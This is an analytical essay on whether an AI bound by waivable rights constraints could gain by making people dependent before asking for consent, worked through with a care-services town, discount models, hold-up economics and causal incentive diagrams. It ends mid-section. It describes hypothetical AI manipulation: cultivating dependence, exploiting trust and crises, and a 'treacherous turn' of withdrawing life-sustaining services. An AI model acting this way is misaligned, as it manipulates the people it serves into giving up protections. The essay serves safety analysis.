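# Would an AI that must respect rights, but may act on waivers, learn to make people dependent before asking for them?

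## What does it mean for an AI to be bound by rights that people can waive?

A rights constraint is a rule that forbids an AI from doing certain things to a person, however much they would benefit others. A waiver is the person's consent, which lifts the constraint for a given act or class of acts. Several proposals for safe AI combine the two, though not always under these names. In these proposals, the AI pursues whatever goal its owner sets, but it may not cross the limits protecting each person unless that person consents.

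Waivers can raise such a system's score, since each one permits an action that the rule had forbidden. The system might get more waivers by letting people come to depend on it before asking for them. The question is whether a system that follows every rule would still end up doing this.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has an AI assistant coordinate its care services. The assistant books home visits, arranges medicine deliveries and lifts to the clinic, and finds a replacement when a carer falls ill. Its designers score it on the residents' total wellbeing. It holds everyone's medical records and could plan better if it shared them with hospitals, pharmacies and care agencies. But it may share a resident's records only if that resident waives their right to privacy.

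### Side constraints

Without the privacy rule, the assistant's objective is the sum W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where uᵢ is how well resident i is doing. Suppose sharing all the records makes 9,800 residents better off by 1 unit each, through shorter waits, and 200 residents worse off by 20 units each, because they have conditions they had kept from employers and relatives. The sum rises by 9,800 − 4,000 = 5,800, so an optimizer, meaning a system that selects, by training or planning, the behaviour that scores highest on an objective, will share the records. Counting the losses of the 200 three times over would prevent this here (12,000 against 9,800), but not in a town where twice as many residents gain. Whatever fixed weight the losses are given, sharing still raises the weighted sum if enough other residents gain.

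The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known alternative in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than as part of the goal to be maximised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces the argument to an analogy between a person and a society, which Nozick rejects. A person may sensibly accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later. A utilitarian, who judges acts by total wellbeing, reasons that a society may likewise accept losses for some people so that others gain more. Nozick replies that a person who accepts the pain also gets the benefit, but in a society the losses and gains fall to different people, so the shorter waits of the 9,800 do not compensate the 200 residents for their losses.

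A side constraint holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches of the same kind. *Nozick on Rights*, a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the stock example of a sheriff who could execute one innocent person to save ten innocents from a riot. A sheriff trying to minimize innocent deaths would carry out the execution, but a side constraint forbids it. Likewise, the care assistant may not leak one resident's file to prevent ten leaks elsewhere.

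Philosophers have attacked this at several points. The Stanford entry notes that a utilitarian need not believe in a social super-person who enjoys the total. The utilitarian can instead hold that reducing total burdens is rational from the outset, and that doing so within a single life is a special case. Richard Arneson's chapter *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick moves illegitimately from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick also left room for an exception to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A designer can adopt the structure of side constraints without winning this dispute, because its practical appeal is that people keep the same protection however many others would benefit from violating their rights.

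### Two proposals for AI

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, apply the structure to machines. Negative rights, such as the right to life or to property, protect their holder from interference, whereas positive rights, such as a right to education, entitle the holder to something. They propose that every AI system should respect a core of negative rights that most states already recognise, and should pursue its own goal within those limits. One of their examples is a system that has to keep a house clean, which needs side constraints because it could achieve its goal by getting rid of the inhabitants.

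Courts or special commissions would decide what counts as a violation, and the AI would learn to predict their verdicts before it acts. In the reinforcement-learning version, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the AI subtracts the expected penalty for a violation from the task's reward and rules out any plan above a set level of risk. The penalty has to be so large that no success at the task could outweigh it. If the task can earn at most R, and the designers will tolerate a violation with probability at most q, then a penalty of R/q is enough, because any plan riskier than q loses more in expected penalty than it could gain. If q is one in a thousand, the penalty is a thousand times R. (The paper's formula has the probability that the right is *respected* in the denominator, which would make the penalty far too small.) The scheme only works if R is finite, and Bajgar and Horenovsky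 leave open whether designers can score every task on a bounded scale.

A separate line of work approaches the protected zone mathematically. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch began the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, a series of forum posts arguing that game theory lacks the concept of a boundary. For Critch, a boundary is whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell, and bodies, minds and states have them too. He treats boundaries as more basic than preferences, so that an AI could respect a person without first working out what the person wants. The usual formal tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside, so that the outside affects the inside only through the blanket. A person's Markov blanket is, very roughly, the skin and the senses.

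David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, made boundaries part of a larger plan for AI safety, which had about £50 million in British government funding. In a 2024 forum dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says he wants formal injunctions against harming people and disrespecting their autonomy and, more ambitiously, against shutting humans out of cooperation. He agrees that boundaries will not cover all of safety.

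### Why the rights have to be waivable

The same dialogue contains the standard case for waivers. A patient with a tumour consents to surgery. An AI that protected bodily boundaries without allowing for consent would block the operation, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could override it. To handle such cases, davidad looks to "boundary protocols", Critch's idea about how agents may safely open up to one another. As of February 2024, davidad did not see how to fill in the mathematical details, so the part of the theory that deals with consent was unfinished.

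Nozick builds consent into his constraints. Individuals may not serve as means to other people's ends "without their consent", and someone who agrees to a boxing match waives the right not to be hit on the nose. Nozick also wanted rights to rule out paternalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they must therefore protect a person's choices even when those choices leave that person worse off. Under a constraint of this kind, a waiver is not invalid merely because signing it was a bad idea.

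Waivers would hardly matter on a rival reading of rights. In one chapter Nozick allows some boundary crossings without consent, provided the victim receives due compensation. Lawyers call that a liability rule. An AI that needs waivers operates under a property rule instead, which allows a crossing only if the holder agrees. Under a liability rule, the care assistant could send out a file without asking and pay for the damage. The Stanford entry finds the liability rule hard to reconcile with the tone of the rest of the book, and notes that Nozick later returns to the property rule.

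In Bajgar and Horenovsky's scheme, the AI would presumably learn to account for waivers by predicting judges, who treat many intrusions as lawful when the person agreed to them. A signed waiver reduces the penalty for sharing a file from a thousand times the value of the best possible result to zero.

### What the constraint leaves open

The privacy rule forbids the assistant to share a file without a waiver, but it may still allow acts that make the resident more likely to sign one. For example, the assistant infringes nobody's privacy by offering more home visits or by becoming the only service whose phone number people remember.

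A boundary theory similarly permits many acts. In January 2024 davidad answered a list of test cases from a reader of the forum post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. By his definition, an act pierces a boundary if it makes a model of the person as a bounded agent predict less accurately than it would have otherwise. The table lists his verdicts beside their closest counterparts in the care town.

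| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | Counterpart in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Giving people free food that they would have bought | Probably not, if they keep the usual control over whether to accept | Extra services at no charge |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not, since it is an omission | Ending a service |
| Offering a bad trade to someone sure to accept it | Definitely not, if nobody has corrupted the tendency | Asking for a waiver at a moment of need |
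| Showing the advertisement that makes the person accept | Maybe | Messages that make signing attractive |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | None |

The first three rows, taken in order, make up the plan of supplying a service until people stop keeping alternatives, then offering them a poor bargain and ending the service if they refuse. Each step passes by itself. Whether the sequence passes is less clear, because the verdict on the bad trade covers only tendencies that are "not counterfactually corrupted", which would exclude a system that had worn down its users' judgement. The definition does not settle whether years of good service that leave people out of practice amount to corruption. davidad calls advertising a weak point of the whole concept and asks for further criteria against psychological harm. He also wants positive goals, such as providing clean water and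 food, alongside the prohibitions. Those goals would keep an AI from cutting off necessities, but it could still require a waiver for everything else.

A commenter on the same post pointed out a problem with the obvious fix, which is to widen the protected zone to cover anything that affects how a person will answer. If the boundary includes a person's entire state, everyone constantly crosses everyone else's boundary, and the theory has to rely on some notion of implied consent. For example, the care assistant can hardly book a visit without affecting how its client feels about it.

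A commenter in another forum discussion, *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, describes the starkest case. An AI automates the entire economy, waits until humanity can no longer run civilisation alone, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep people alive. The commenter calls this an evil treacherous turn, even though the AI has "respected" every boundary. Someone in the thread tries to save the theory by replying that people plan their lives around a promise of support, so an AI that breaks the agreement steals from them, and theft is a violation. This works only where there was an agreement with terms, and an AI that had offered its services month by month could stop without breaking any.

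The commenter's AI stops without asking for anything. Suppose it instead asked people who cannot do without it to waive their rights. They would sign the form, and the constraint would lift as its designers intended. This case is milder and harder to object to, because nobody dies and there is a signature on file.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, makes a similar point from moral philosophy. He considers an AI that follows a duty-based ethics and concludes that having children is wrong because it exposes new people to harm. Even if its rules kept it from using force, it could try to persuade a small group of leaders, or acquire by permissible means a large share of the resources that civilisation runs on and refuse to sell them at affordable prices. D'Alessandro also doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between manipulation and honest persuasion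 when the speaker has superhuman skill. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a version closer to present-day software, in which future systems manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

Bajgar and Horenovsky recognize that when a constraint blocks the best plan, an optimizer may settle on the "nearest unblocked strategy", which keeps to the letter of the constraint but defeats its purpose. They also concede that their AI would have an incentive to manipulate the people who judge it, and list this among the main open challenges. A waivable right gives each resident a similar deciding role, without staff or rules of procedure to fall back on.

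They propose stating constraints as general values, which may rule out more than a list of banned acts would, and making those values part of what the system optimizes. They tested the idea on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with a plan in which a recommender feeds users conspiracy videos until they become easier to predict. GPT-3 classed the plan as a breach of freedom of thought. They acknowledge that this is only one illustration, and the plan is crude. Reliable home care would contain far fewer signs of a breach for a classifier to detect.

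These arguments from imagined cases show that a rights constraint can allow an AI to make people dependent before asking them for waivers, but they are not evidence that any system would do this.

### Dependence and planning ahead

Reliance is how much a person uses the AI for things they value. Dependence is reliance that would be hard to give up, because alternatives, skills or relationships have been lost or never built. A resident who lets the assistant book every visit relies on it, but she doesn't depend on it while she could still ring the district nurse herself. She becomes dependent once the nurse's line has closed and the neighbours have given up their rota.

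Cultivation is behaviour that raises dependence and that a planner or training process selects *because* dependence raises later reward. The reason for selection matters because good care makes people dependent too. One can test for cultivation by removing the later reward that comes from dependence and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the assistant would still have taken over the nurse's calls because it answers faster, taking them over was not cultivation, even though the residents end up just as dependent.

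The standard model for decisions made over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In the care town, the state would include who uses the assistant, what alternatives they still have and who has signed a waiver. The reward would be the month's total wellbeing.

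The planning horizon is how far into the future training or planning counts rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per month, a reward a year away counts for 28 percent as much as an immediate one, but with γ at 0.5 it counts for only about 0.024 percent. At the lower value, the AI would therefore gain almost nothing from creating dependence that brings a reward next year.

In this model, the privacy rule removes the action "share this resident's file" from every state in which the resident has not signed a waiver, and a waiver restores it. The rule leaves in place the actions that lead from an unsigned state to a signed one. An optimal policy will use them whenever the discounted value of what follows the signature exceeds the value given up to get it.

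### Three claims

The worry about such a system bundles together three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

Whether the AI scores higher by building dependence before asking for waivers than by asking on the first day or never asking depends on its objective and the town. We can calculate the answer once we know the numbers. If nearly all residents would sign straight away, the AI would gain little by waiting.

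Training may never produce the policy that would earn the most reward. A training run tries a limited range of behaviour, and if it scores each conversation separately, a waiver signed eight months later does nothing to reinforce the friendly calls that led to it. But if dependent residents sign more often and training also rewards those earlier calls, it can reinforce whatever made the residents dependent, even if no one intended that.

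Whether people would in fact waive their rights is a question about psychology, and no analysis of the AI can settle it. A resident who cannot get through a week without the assistant may sign any waiver it sends her, or she may take the form as a threat and call the mayor. Whether a dependent person's waiver ought to count is a separate question for ethics and law.

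## When would it pay to build dependence before asking?

An AI would score higher by building dependence first if the better chance of getting a waiver later outweighs the delay and the effort of building it. A two-period model with illustrative numbers shows this trade-off. The model covers only whether the plan would score higher.

### A two-period model

Suppose the care assistant may ask a resident for her waiver only once. If it asks straight away, she agrees with probability p₀ = 0.1. If it first spends one period on cultivation, taking over her errands until she would struggle without it, she agrees with probability p₁ = 0.7. Getting the waiver adds V = 100 to the assistant's reward, cultivation subtracts k = 20, and any reward that arrives a period later is multiplied by a discount factor g.

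Asking now has an expected value of p₀V = 10. Cultivating first is worth g·p₁V − k, or 70g − 20. So cultivation wins when

g > (p₀V + k) / (p₁V) = 30/70 ≈ 0.43.

Here g covers the whole period of cultivation. If that takes a year, a g of 0.43 corresponds to a monthly discount factor of about 0.93. With a monthly factor of 0.9, g would be only 0.28, and the assistant would ask at once. A one-in-five chance that the resident moves away or dies in the meantime would lower a g of 0.5 to 0.4, which is enough to make the assistant ask at once.

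| Change to the model | Cultivation wins when g is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Building reliance earns 5 instead of costing 20 | 0.07 |
| V is 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.17 |
| Half of residents would sign at once (p₀ = 0.5) | 1.00, so never |
| The waiver brings 10 every period instead of 100 once | 0.78 |

Good service usually earns reward in its own right. If building reliance earns 5, the threshold drops to 0.07, assuming that an assistant that asks on the first day gives up the 5. If it can ask early and still collect the 5, the threshold is 0.14. Such an assistant would take over the errands even if waivers did not exist, so taking them over is not cultivation, and the prospect of a waiver affects only the timing of its request.

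V is the gain to everyone else, so it grows with the population. Suppose one resident's file would help doctors trace a hereditary heart condition through hundreds of families. With V at 1,000 and k still at 20, the threshold is 0.17. A larger V would lower the threshold towards p₀/p₁, about 0.14, but not below it, because the better odds still have to make up for the delay.

The advantage of cultivating over asking at once is V(g·p₁ − p₀) − k. At g = 0.9, it is 33 when V is 100 and 510 when V is 1,000, so an assistant with limited time would concentrate on the person whose right blocks the most. A side constraint stops the number of beneficiaries from justifying a violation, but that number still affects whom the assistant would gain from cultivating.

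An assistant scored on total wellbeing counts the target's own losses. Any harm that dependence does to her is part of k, and any harm from the waiver is subtracted from V. But her losses don't grow with the town, so counting them protects her less in a city than in a village.

Building dependence first is worse than asking at once when enough people would agree anyway. If half would sign on the first day, asking then is worth 50, and building dependence first can at best equal that, even with no discounting. It also does badly when a waiver's benefits arrive slowly and the AI discounts heavily. A waiver that brings 10 every period is worth 10/(1 − g), which is 100 at g = 0.9 but only 20 at g = 0.5.

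### If the AI can ask again

Now suppose the assistant can ask on the first day, cultivate the resident only if she refuses, and ask again without penalty. At g = 0.9, staying silent until she is dependent is worth 43. Assume the 70 percent who would sign once dependent include the 10 percent who would sign on the first day. Then 60 of every 90 residents who refuse at first, or 67 percent, would sign once dependent, and cultivating one of them is worth 0.9 × 66.7 − 20 = 40. Since nine residents in ten refuse at first, asking first is worth 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. When asking again carries no penalty, staying silent never beats asking first, so the best policy is to ask at once and cultivate the people who refuse.

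So the assistant gains from building dependence before asking only if early refusals have a downside for it, though the downside can be small. If an early request puts the people who refuse on their guard, and the share of them who sign later falls from 67 percent to below about 63 percent, the assistant does better to wait until they depend on it before asking.

Android apps need the user's permission to read sensitive data such as location. Since Android 11, a user who taps "Deny" more than once for a permission no longer sees that app's requests for it, according to Google's Android developer documentation. The rule protects users from nagging, but it also gives an app that expects a refusal a reason to wait until the user needs the feature before asking.

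### Why dependent people might agree

In the model, the assumed chance of a waiver is 0.1 without dependence and 0.7 with it. A dependent person might lose more by refusing (the leverage channel), scrutinize requests less (the trust channel), or come to care less about the right (the preference channel).

Leverage, trust and preference can combine to change the resident's decision. Suppose she signs when L > q·h + v, where L is what she expects to lose by refusing, q is how likely she thinks it is that someone will misuse her file, h is the harm that misuse would do, and v is the value she puts on privacy for its own sake. At first L is 4, q is 0.4, h is 20 and v is 6, so she refuses because 4 is less than 14. A year later L has risen to 8 (leverage), q has fallen to 0.1 (trust) and v has fallen to 5 (preference). She now signs because 8 is greater than 7, though none of the three changes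 would have been enough alone.

**Leverage.** In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) equated one party's power over another with the other's dependence on the first. Dependence rises with how much a person wants what the other party can provide, and falls with how easily they can get it elsewhere. Emerson measured power by the resistance it could overcome, and did not confine it to one area of life. Someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime. An assistant that helps with errands could similarly gain power over a decision about medical records.

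An app or assistant can have leverage over a user without threatening her, because her refusal can make the service worse even when nobody is punishing her. A navigation app, for example, cannot give directions to a user who withholds her location. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* tells app makers to keep as much of the app working as they can after a refusal, and not to press users to change their minds. Even in an app that follows this advice, the user loses the feature, and she loses more the more she relies on it. In the care town, if a resident refuses to let an assistant show her file to the pharmacist, the assistant cannot check a new prescription against her old ones.

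An optimizer could increase this leverage by designing its most useful features around data that it does not yet have permission to share. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a feature had to use that data or was deliberately designed to require it. The timing of the request would not help much, because honest developers who follow the Android guide also wait to ask until the user starts using the feature that requires the permission.

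Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an agent with unknown motives. The agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate information or useful services. In some situations, it then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

Suppose a resident initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. She expects a trustworthy one never to lapse, and an untrustworthy one to have an 80 percent chance of getting through any given month without a visible lapse. After twelve faultless months, she should be about 94 percent confident that it is trustworthy. But an assistant that is waiting to ask for a waiver has a strong reason to avoid lapses, so the faultless year is much weaker evidence than she supposes. Even if she is right to trust the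 assistant to book visits, that trust can mislead her when it asks for a waiver, because the waiver may help everyone except her.

**Preference.** People under pressure from a more powerful party may change their values so that complying hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction. In his example, a young woman with a puritanical upbringing badly wants to date, and she may revise her moral views when the man she is seeing makes sexual advances. Similarly, a resident who has to keep sharing private details to get help might decide that medical privacy was never very important. Emerson pointed out that such a change leaves the imbalance of power in place, so the weaker party stays exposed to the next demand.

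He also expected the weaker party in an unequal relationship to push back. That party may come to want less, find other sources of help, or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. Residents could revive the neighbours' rota or agree that none of them will sign. The AI would have to build dependence faster than these responses reduced it, and Emerson's theory does not predict how often that would happen.

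### Other ways to get a waiver

Cultivation also has to have a higher expected value than the alternatives. Suppose an honest explanation costs 5 and persuades 40 percent of residents, while offering a payment of 30, made only if they sign, persuades 60 percent. Suppose also that a resident has a 30 percent chance of a crisis in the next period, such as a difficult return from hospital, and that 80 percent of people would sign during a crisis. With V at 100, the expected values are as follows.

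| Route | g = 0.9 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Explain honestly, then ask | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Pay for the waiver | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Wait, and ask during a crisis if one comes | 28 | 19 | 12 |
| Cultivate, then ask | 43 | 22 | 8 |

Payment and explanation work immediately, so they keep their value when the AI discounts the future more heavily, while cultivation falls from narrowly the best route to the worst. The exact ranking depends on the assumed success rates.

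Android Developers cites research finding that users are much more comfortable with permission requests when they know the reason for them. In the model, the option of explaining honestly raises the threshold for cultivation from 0.43 to 0.79. However, an explanation works only if the facts favour signing. A resident who has hidden a condition from her employer has good reason to refuse, and a clearer explanation will only confirm it. An AI that could use any method would tend to explain the waivers that benefit the signer and use cultivation for those that don't.

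Payment looks even better to an assistant scored on total wellbeing, because the resident who receives the money is part of the total. If the payment counts as a pure transfer, paying her is worth 60 at any discount factor, more than cultivation can ever reach in the basic model. But a resident who knows what her signature is worth can hold out for more. When V is 1,000, she might ask for several hundred. She can't bargain as hard once she can't manage without the assistant, so an AI might cultivate her to lower the price.

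Asking during a crisis takes no investment, only knowledge of when people are vulnerable. With these numbers, it beats both asking now and cultivating dependence when g is between 0.32 and 0.51. Cultivating dependence also helps with this plan, because the more people rely on an assistant, the more of their crises it will know about. For example, an assistant that books someone's transport home from hospital learns of that crisis early.

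### Hold-up and switching costs

Economists have long studied relationships that one side cannot easily leave, and have shown how exploiting that dependence can be profitable. But their work concerns firms that pursue profit, so it cannot establish that training would lead an AI to exploit dependence.

Hold-up occurs when someone makes an investment that is worth far more inside a relationship than outside it, and the other party then demands better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who promises $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is installed, the owner's best alternative is a second publisher who would pay $3,500 a day. The first publisher can therefore cut the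 rent almost to $3,500 and keep the press, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. Without a second publisher, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day, because the press would be worth only $1,000 a day elsewhere.

Residents make investments of this kind, without thinking of them as such, when they learn the assistant's routines and let the rota lapse. The most the assistant can extract from a resident through leverage is the difference between its value to her and the value of the next best help.

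The press owner can also hold up the publisher by threatening to remove the press. The threat is credible even if removing the press would be illegal, because a newspaper cannot miss several editions while a court decides. Klein and colleagues give this as a reason newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry, generally do not. Like the newspaper, a resident who needs medicine tonight cannot wait for a court.

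Firms can also plan for lock-in from the beginning. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey markets with switching costs, where changing supplier takes money, time or effort. In their simplest model, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods and cannot commit to later prices. Suppose the service costs 10 per period to provide and switching costs the customer 4. In the second period, her supplier can charge up to 14, because she would pay a rival 10 plus the 4 for switching. Both firms foresee this, so they compete for her in the first period until the price falls to 6. Over the two periods she pays 20, which is what the service costs to provide.

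A firm in such a market chooses between investing in customers and harvesting them. It values its position at today's profit plus δ times the future value of its customer base, where δ plays the role of g. A lower δ makes it charge more now and build less of a base. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study by Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein, which found that during recessions, the supermarket chains under the most financial pressure raised their prices relative to other chains. One would expect this of firms that need money now and care less about next year's customers, and it is evidence that the planning horizon affects how much firms invest in lock-in.

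A monopolist may have less reason to start with low prices, since its customers have nowhere else to go. By the same reasoning, an assistant gains most from building dependence while residents still have other sources of help. If it starts as their only source, it doesn't need to build dependence before asking for waivers.

Facebook's history is closer to the case of a waiver, because its users gave up privacy. Srinivasan (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, argues that the company won users from rival networks partly by promising to protect their privacy. A summary of her argument, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Can Antitrust Law Rein in Facebook's Data Mining Profit Machine*, quotes an early promise never to use cookies to collect private information from users. In her account, Facebook tried in 2007 and again in 2010 to go back on its promise not to track people,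 and retreated both times because users still had other networks to choose from. It succeeded only after it had more than a billion users and competitors had left the market.

Srinivasan is making a legal case, and the sequence she describes does not establish that Facebook planned the change from the start. The sequence also resembles the model with repeated requests more than the one with a single late request, because Facebook tried to loosen the terms before users were dependent and succeeded later despite its early failures.

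### Would foresight, competition or contracts prevent it?

Firms that expect hold-up protect themselves. A publisher may keep standby facilities, and a press owner may avoid equipment that only one customer can use. A resident could likewise call the district nurse for one visit in five. But each step towards dependence is small and sensible when she takes it, and she cannot keep the alternatives going by herself, since the nurse's line closes when enough other residents stop ringing it. Farrell and Klemperer note that where many people's choices interact, what others have done may leave one consumer with no real choice.

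Foresight can also restrain the stronger party. Businesses often keep promises that no court would enforce, because cheating would lose them future business. Klein and colleagues explain that this works if the discounted value of that business exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. Suppose residents' goodwill brings the assistant 15 in every later period, and that it would lose all of this by asking for a waiver worth 100. At g = 0.9 the goodwill is worth 135, so the assistant should not ask. At g = 0.5 it is worth only 15, less than the waiver. So although patience makes building dependence more attractive, it can also make exploiting that dependence less attractive.

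Goodwill is at risk only if people can leave or can warn others who have yet to join, and dependence keeps them from leaving. The AI also has less reason to protect its reputation when a relationship is about to end, because there is no later business to lose. A permanent waiver that covers everything has a similar effect, because the AI will never need that resident's consent again, while a narrow waiver that expires gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

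In the simplest model of switching costs, competition compensates customers in advance for the higher prices they will pay once locked in. The customer who pays 14 in the second period already got the extra 4 back in the first, even if she didn't foresee the higher price, because the firms foresaw it and competed for her. This result is fragile, though. Firms may spend their expected gains on advertising instead of better early deals, and Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise profits overall. New suppliers can often attract new customers but struggle to win those who are already locked in.

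Rival AI companies might therefore compete to give residents generous help at first. That would compensate people for becoming dependent without reducing their dependence. If the rival assistants were all scored on the town's total wellbeing, even that compensation could disappear. Unlike firms competing for customers, assistants with the same objective gain nothing by winning residents from each other.

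The remaining safeguard is a binding contract. If a supplier could commit to every future price and level of quality, lock-in would give it no power. For the care assistant, the contract would have to state which waivers it may request and what happens to the service after a refusal. The second term is hard to write because a supplier can exploit customers through poor quality as well as high prices. Farrell and Klemperer point out that fixing the price does little if nobody can specify the quality.

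Klein and colleagues describe a carefully drafted contract that left General Motors dependent on its supplier, Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. This commitment protected Fisher so that it could safely invest in specialised machinery, but it also tied General Motors to Fisher. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply, General Motors came to regard the price as far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Ronald Coase later disputed this account.

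Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such gaps are routine. People cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Designers misspecify an AI's rewards for similar reasons. Law and custom fill some of the gaps in human contracts. A court might decide that a care agreement rules out bargaining over medicine in the middle of the night, even if no clause mentions it. An AI that optimizes its stated reward is not bound by such implied terms unless its designers find a way to build them in. But designers, unlike firms, can put some promises directly into the software, such as a limit on when the AI may ask.

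Suppose the town's contract forbids the assistant to make any service conditional on a waiver. If the resident can waive this protection, as she can her privacy, she is most likely to do so once she is dependent. To prevent that, the contract would have to make this one protection unwaivable.

Klein and colleagues expect the two sides to merge when hold-up is severe enough, as General Motors and Fisher did. A town could similarly own its assistant, which would protect residents from an outside company. But the other residents gain from a waiver, and they would now be the owners, so the woman whose file could help hundreds of families would face a request from her own neighbours.

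## What does the theory of manipulation incentives predict?

The two-period model needed a number for every quantity, including the chance that a resident signs and the value of her waiver. Designers seldom have such numbers before a system goes into use, but they usually know what it can affect and what earns it reward. One branch of AI theory uses only those facts to show where a system could gain by changing the people it serves. Later work adds rewards and time to examine how long the planning horizon must be before changing people benefits the system. Neither deals with waivers, so each result applies to the care town only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

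### Paths from action to reward

A causal influence diagram is a set of labelled points joined by arrows. Some points stand for the system's decisions, some for its rewards, and the rest for anything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. An arrow from one point to another means the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

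In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, the expected reward would change if X took the value it would have had under a different decision while the actual decision and its other effects stayed the same. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward.

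Their example is a recommender, a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so there is a path from the posts to the reward through the user's opinions. A recommender might raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user may be easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the recommender has no control incentive on them because it cannot change them.

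In the care town, the path starts with an early action, such as taking over a resident's errands. That action raises her dependence, which affects whether she signs a waiver. The waiver permits the assistant to perform more acts, and those acts raise the town's total wellbeing, which is the reward. Dependence and the waiver both lie on this path, so the diagram allows a control incentive on each.

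The theory fits this case awkwardly in two ways. First, Everitt and colleagues note that their diagrams don't easily represent causal relationships that change over time, and a waiver changes what the assistant's actions can do. We can handle this by adding a variable for whether the hospital has the file, which depends on both the assistant's choice and the signature. Second, the theorem covers a single decision, while the care assistant makes thousands. The usual answer is to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. *MONA* (2025) instead applies the criterion step by step. It proves that in ordinary reinforcement learning each action has a control incentive on every later state and reward, an incentive its own short-horizon method removes. By that result, a friendly call in January can have a control incentive on how dependent the resident is in August.

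### What a path leaves open

The theorem guarantees that *some* set of numbers consistent with the arrows would create the incentive, but not that the actual numbers do. In the model with a single request, the arrows are the same at g = 0.9 and g = 0.3, but the incentive exists only at g = 0.9. The best policy at g = 0.9 cultivates and then asks, which is worth 43. If the resident's dependence alone fell back to its uncultivated level, the same policy would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11. Because the two values differ, the assistant has a control incentive on dependence. At g = 0.3 the best policy asks at once and is worth 10 whatever happens to her dependence later, so the assistant has no such incentive.

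The diagram also doesn't show whether the incentive is to increase or decrease dependence. If dependent residents resented being asked and signed less often, the assistant would gain by keeping people independent until they had signed, but the diagram would contain the same path through the same variables. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives and requires its user to know the causal relationships in advance.

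An incentive does not mean that a system has learned to act on it, because the definition refers to optimal policies and training may stop well short of one. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define what it is for an AI to intend an outcome, and show that intention and control incentives share the same graphical criteria. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain reward. It can therefore have neither the incentive nor the intention unless the graph contains a path from its decision through the outcome to its reward, and such a path shows only that both are possible.

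Control incentives do match cultivation in one important respect, since both exclude side effects. If good care made residents dependent but their dependence had no effect on reward, the assistant would have no control incentive on dependence, even if every optimal policy produced it.

### Learnable and exploited

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies the diagrams to systems that recommend news and social media posts. The usual model leaves out interests that a user's records do not capture. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add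 a variable for these hidden interests, which recommendations can change and which affect later clicks.

The care assistant's records would have the same gap. They might show that two residents each book three visits a week, but not that one still chats with the district nurse while the other has lost touch with everyone who used to help. The assistant can benefit from dependence without having a concept of it, as long as it learns that requests for waivers succeed more often after a long stretch of help.

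Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect a user's hidden interests. For this, a path must exist and changing those interests must also raise the expected reward. With the single-request numbers, tampering with dependence would be learnable only if g were above 0.43.

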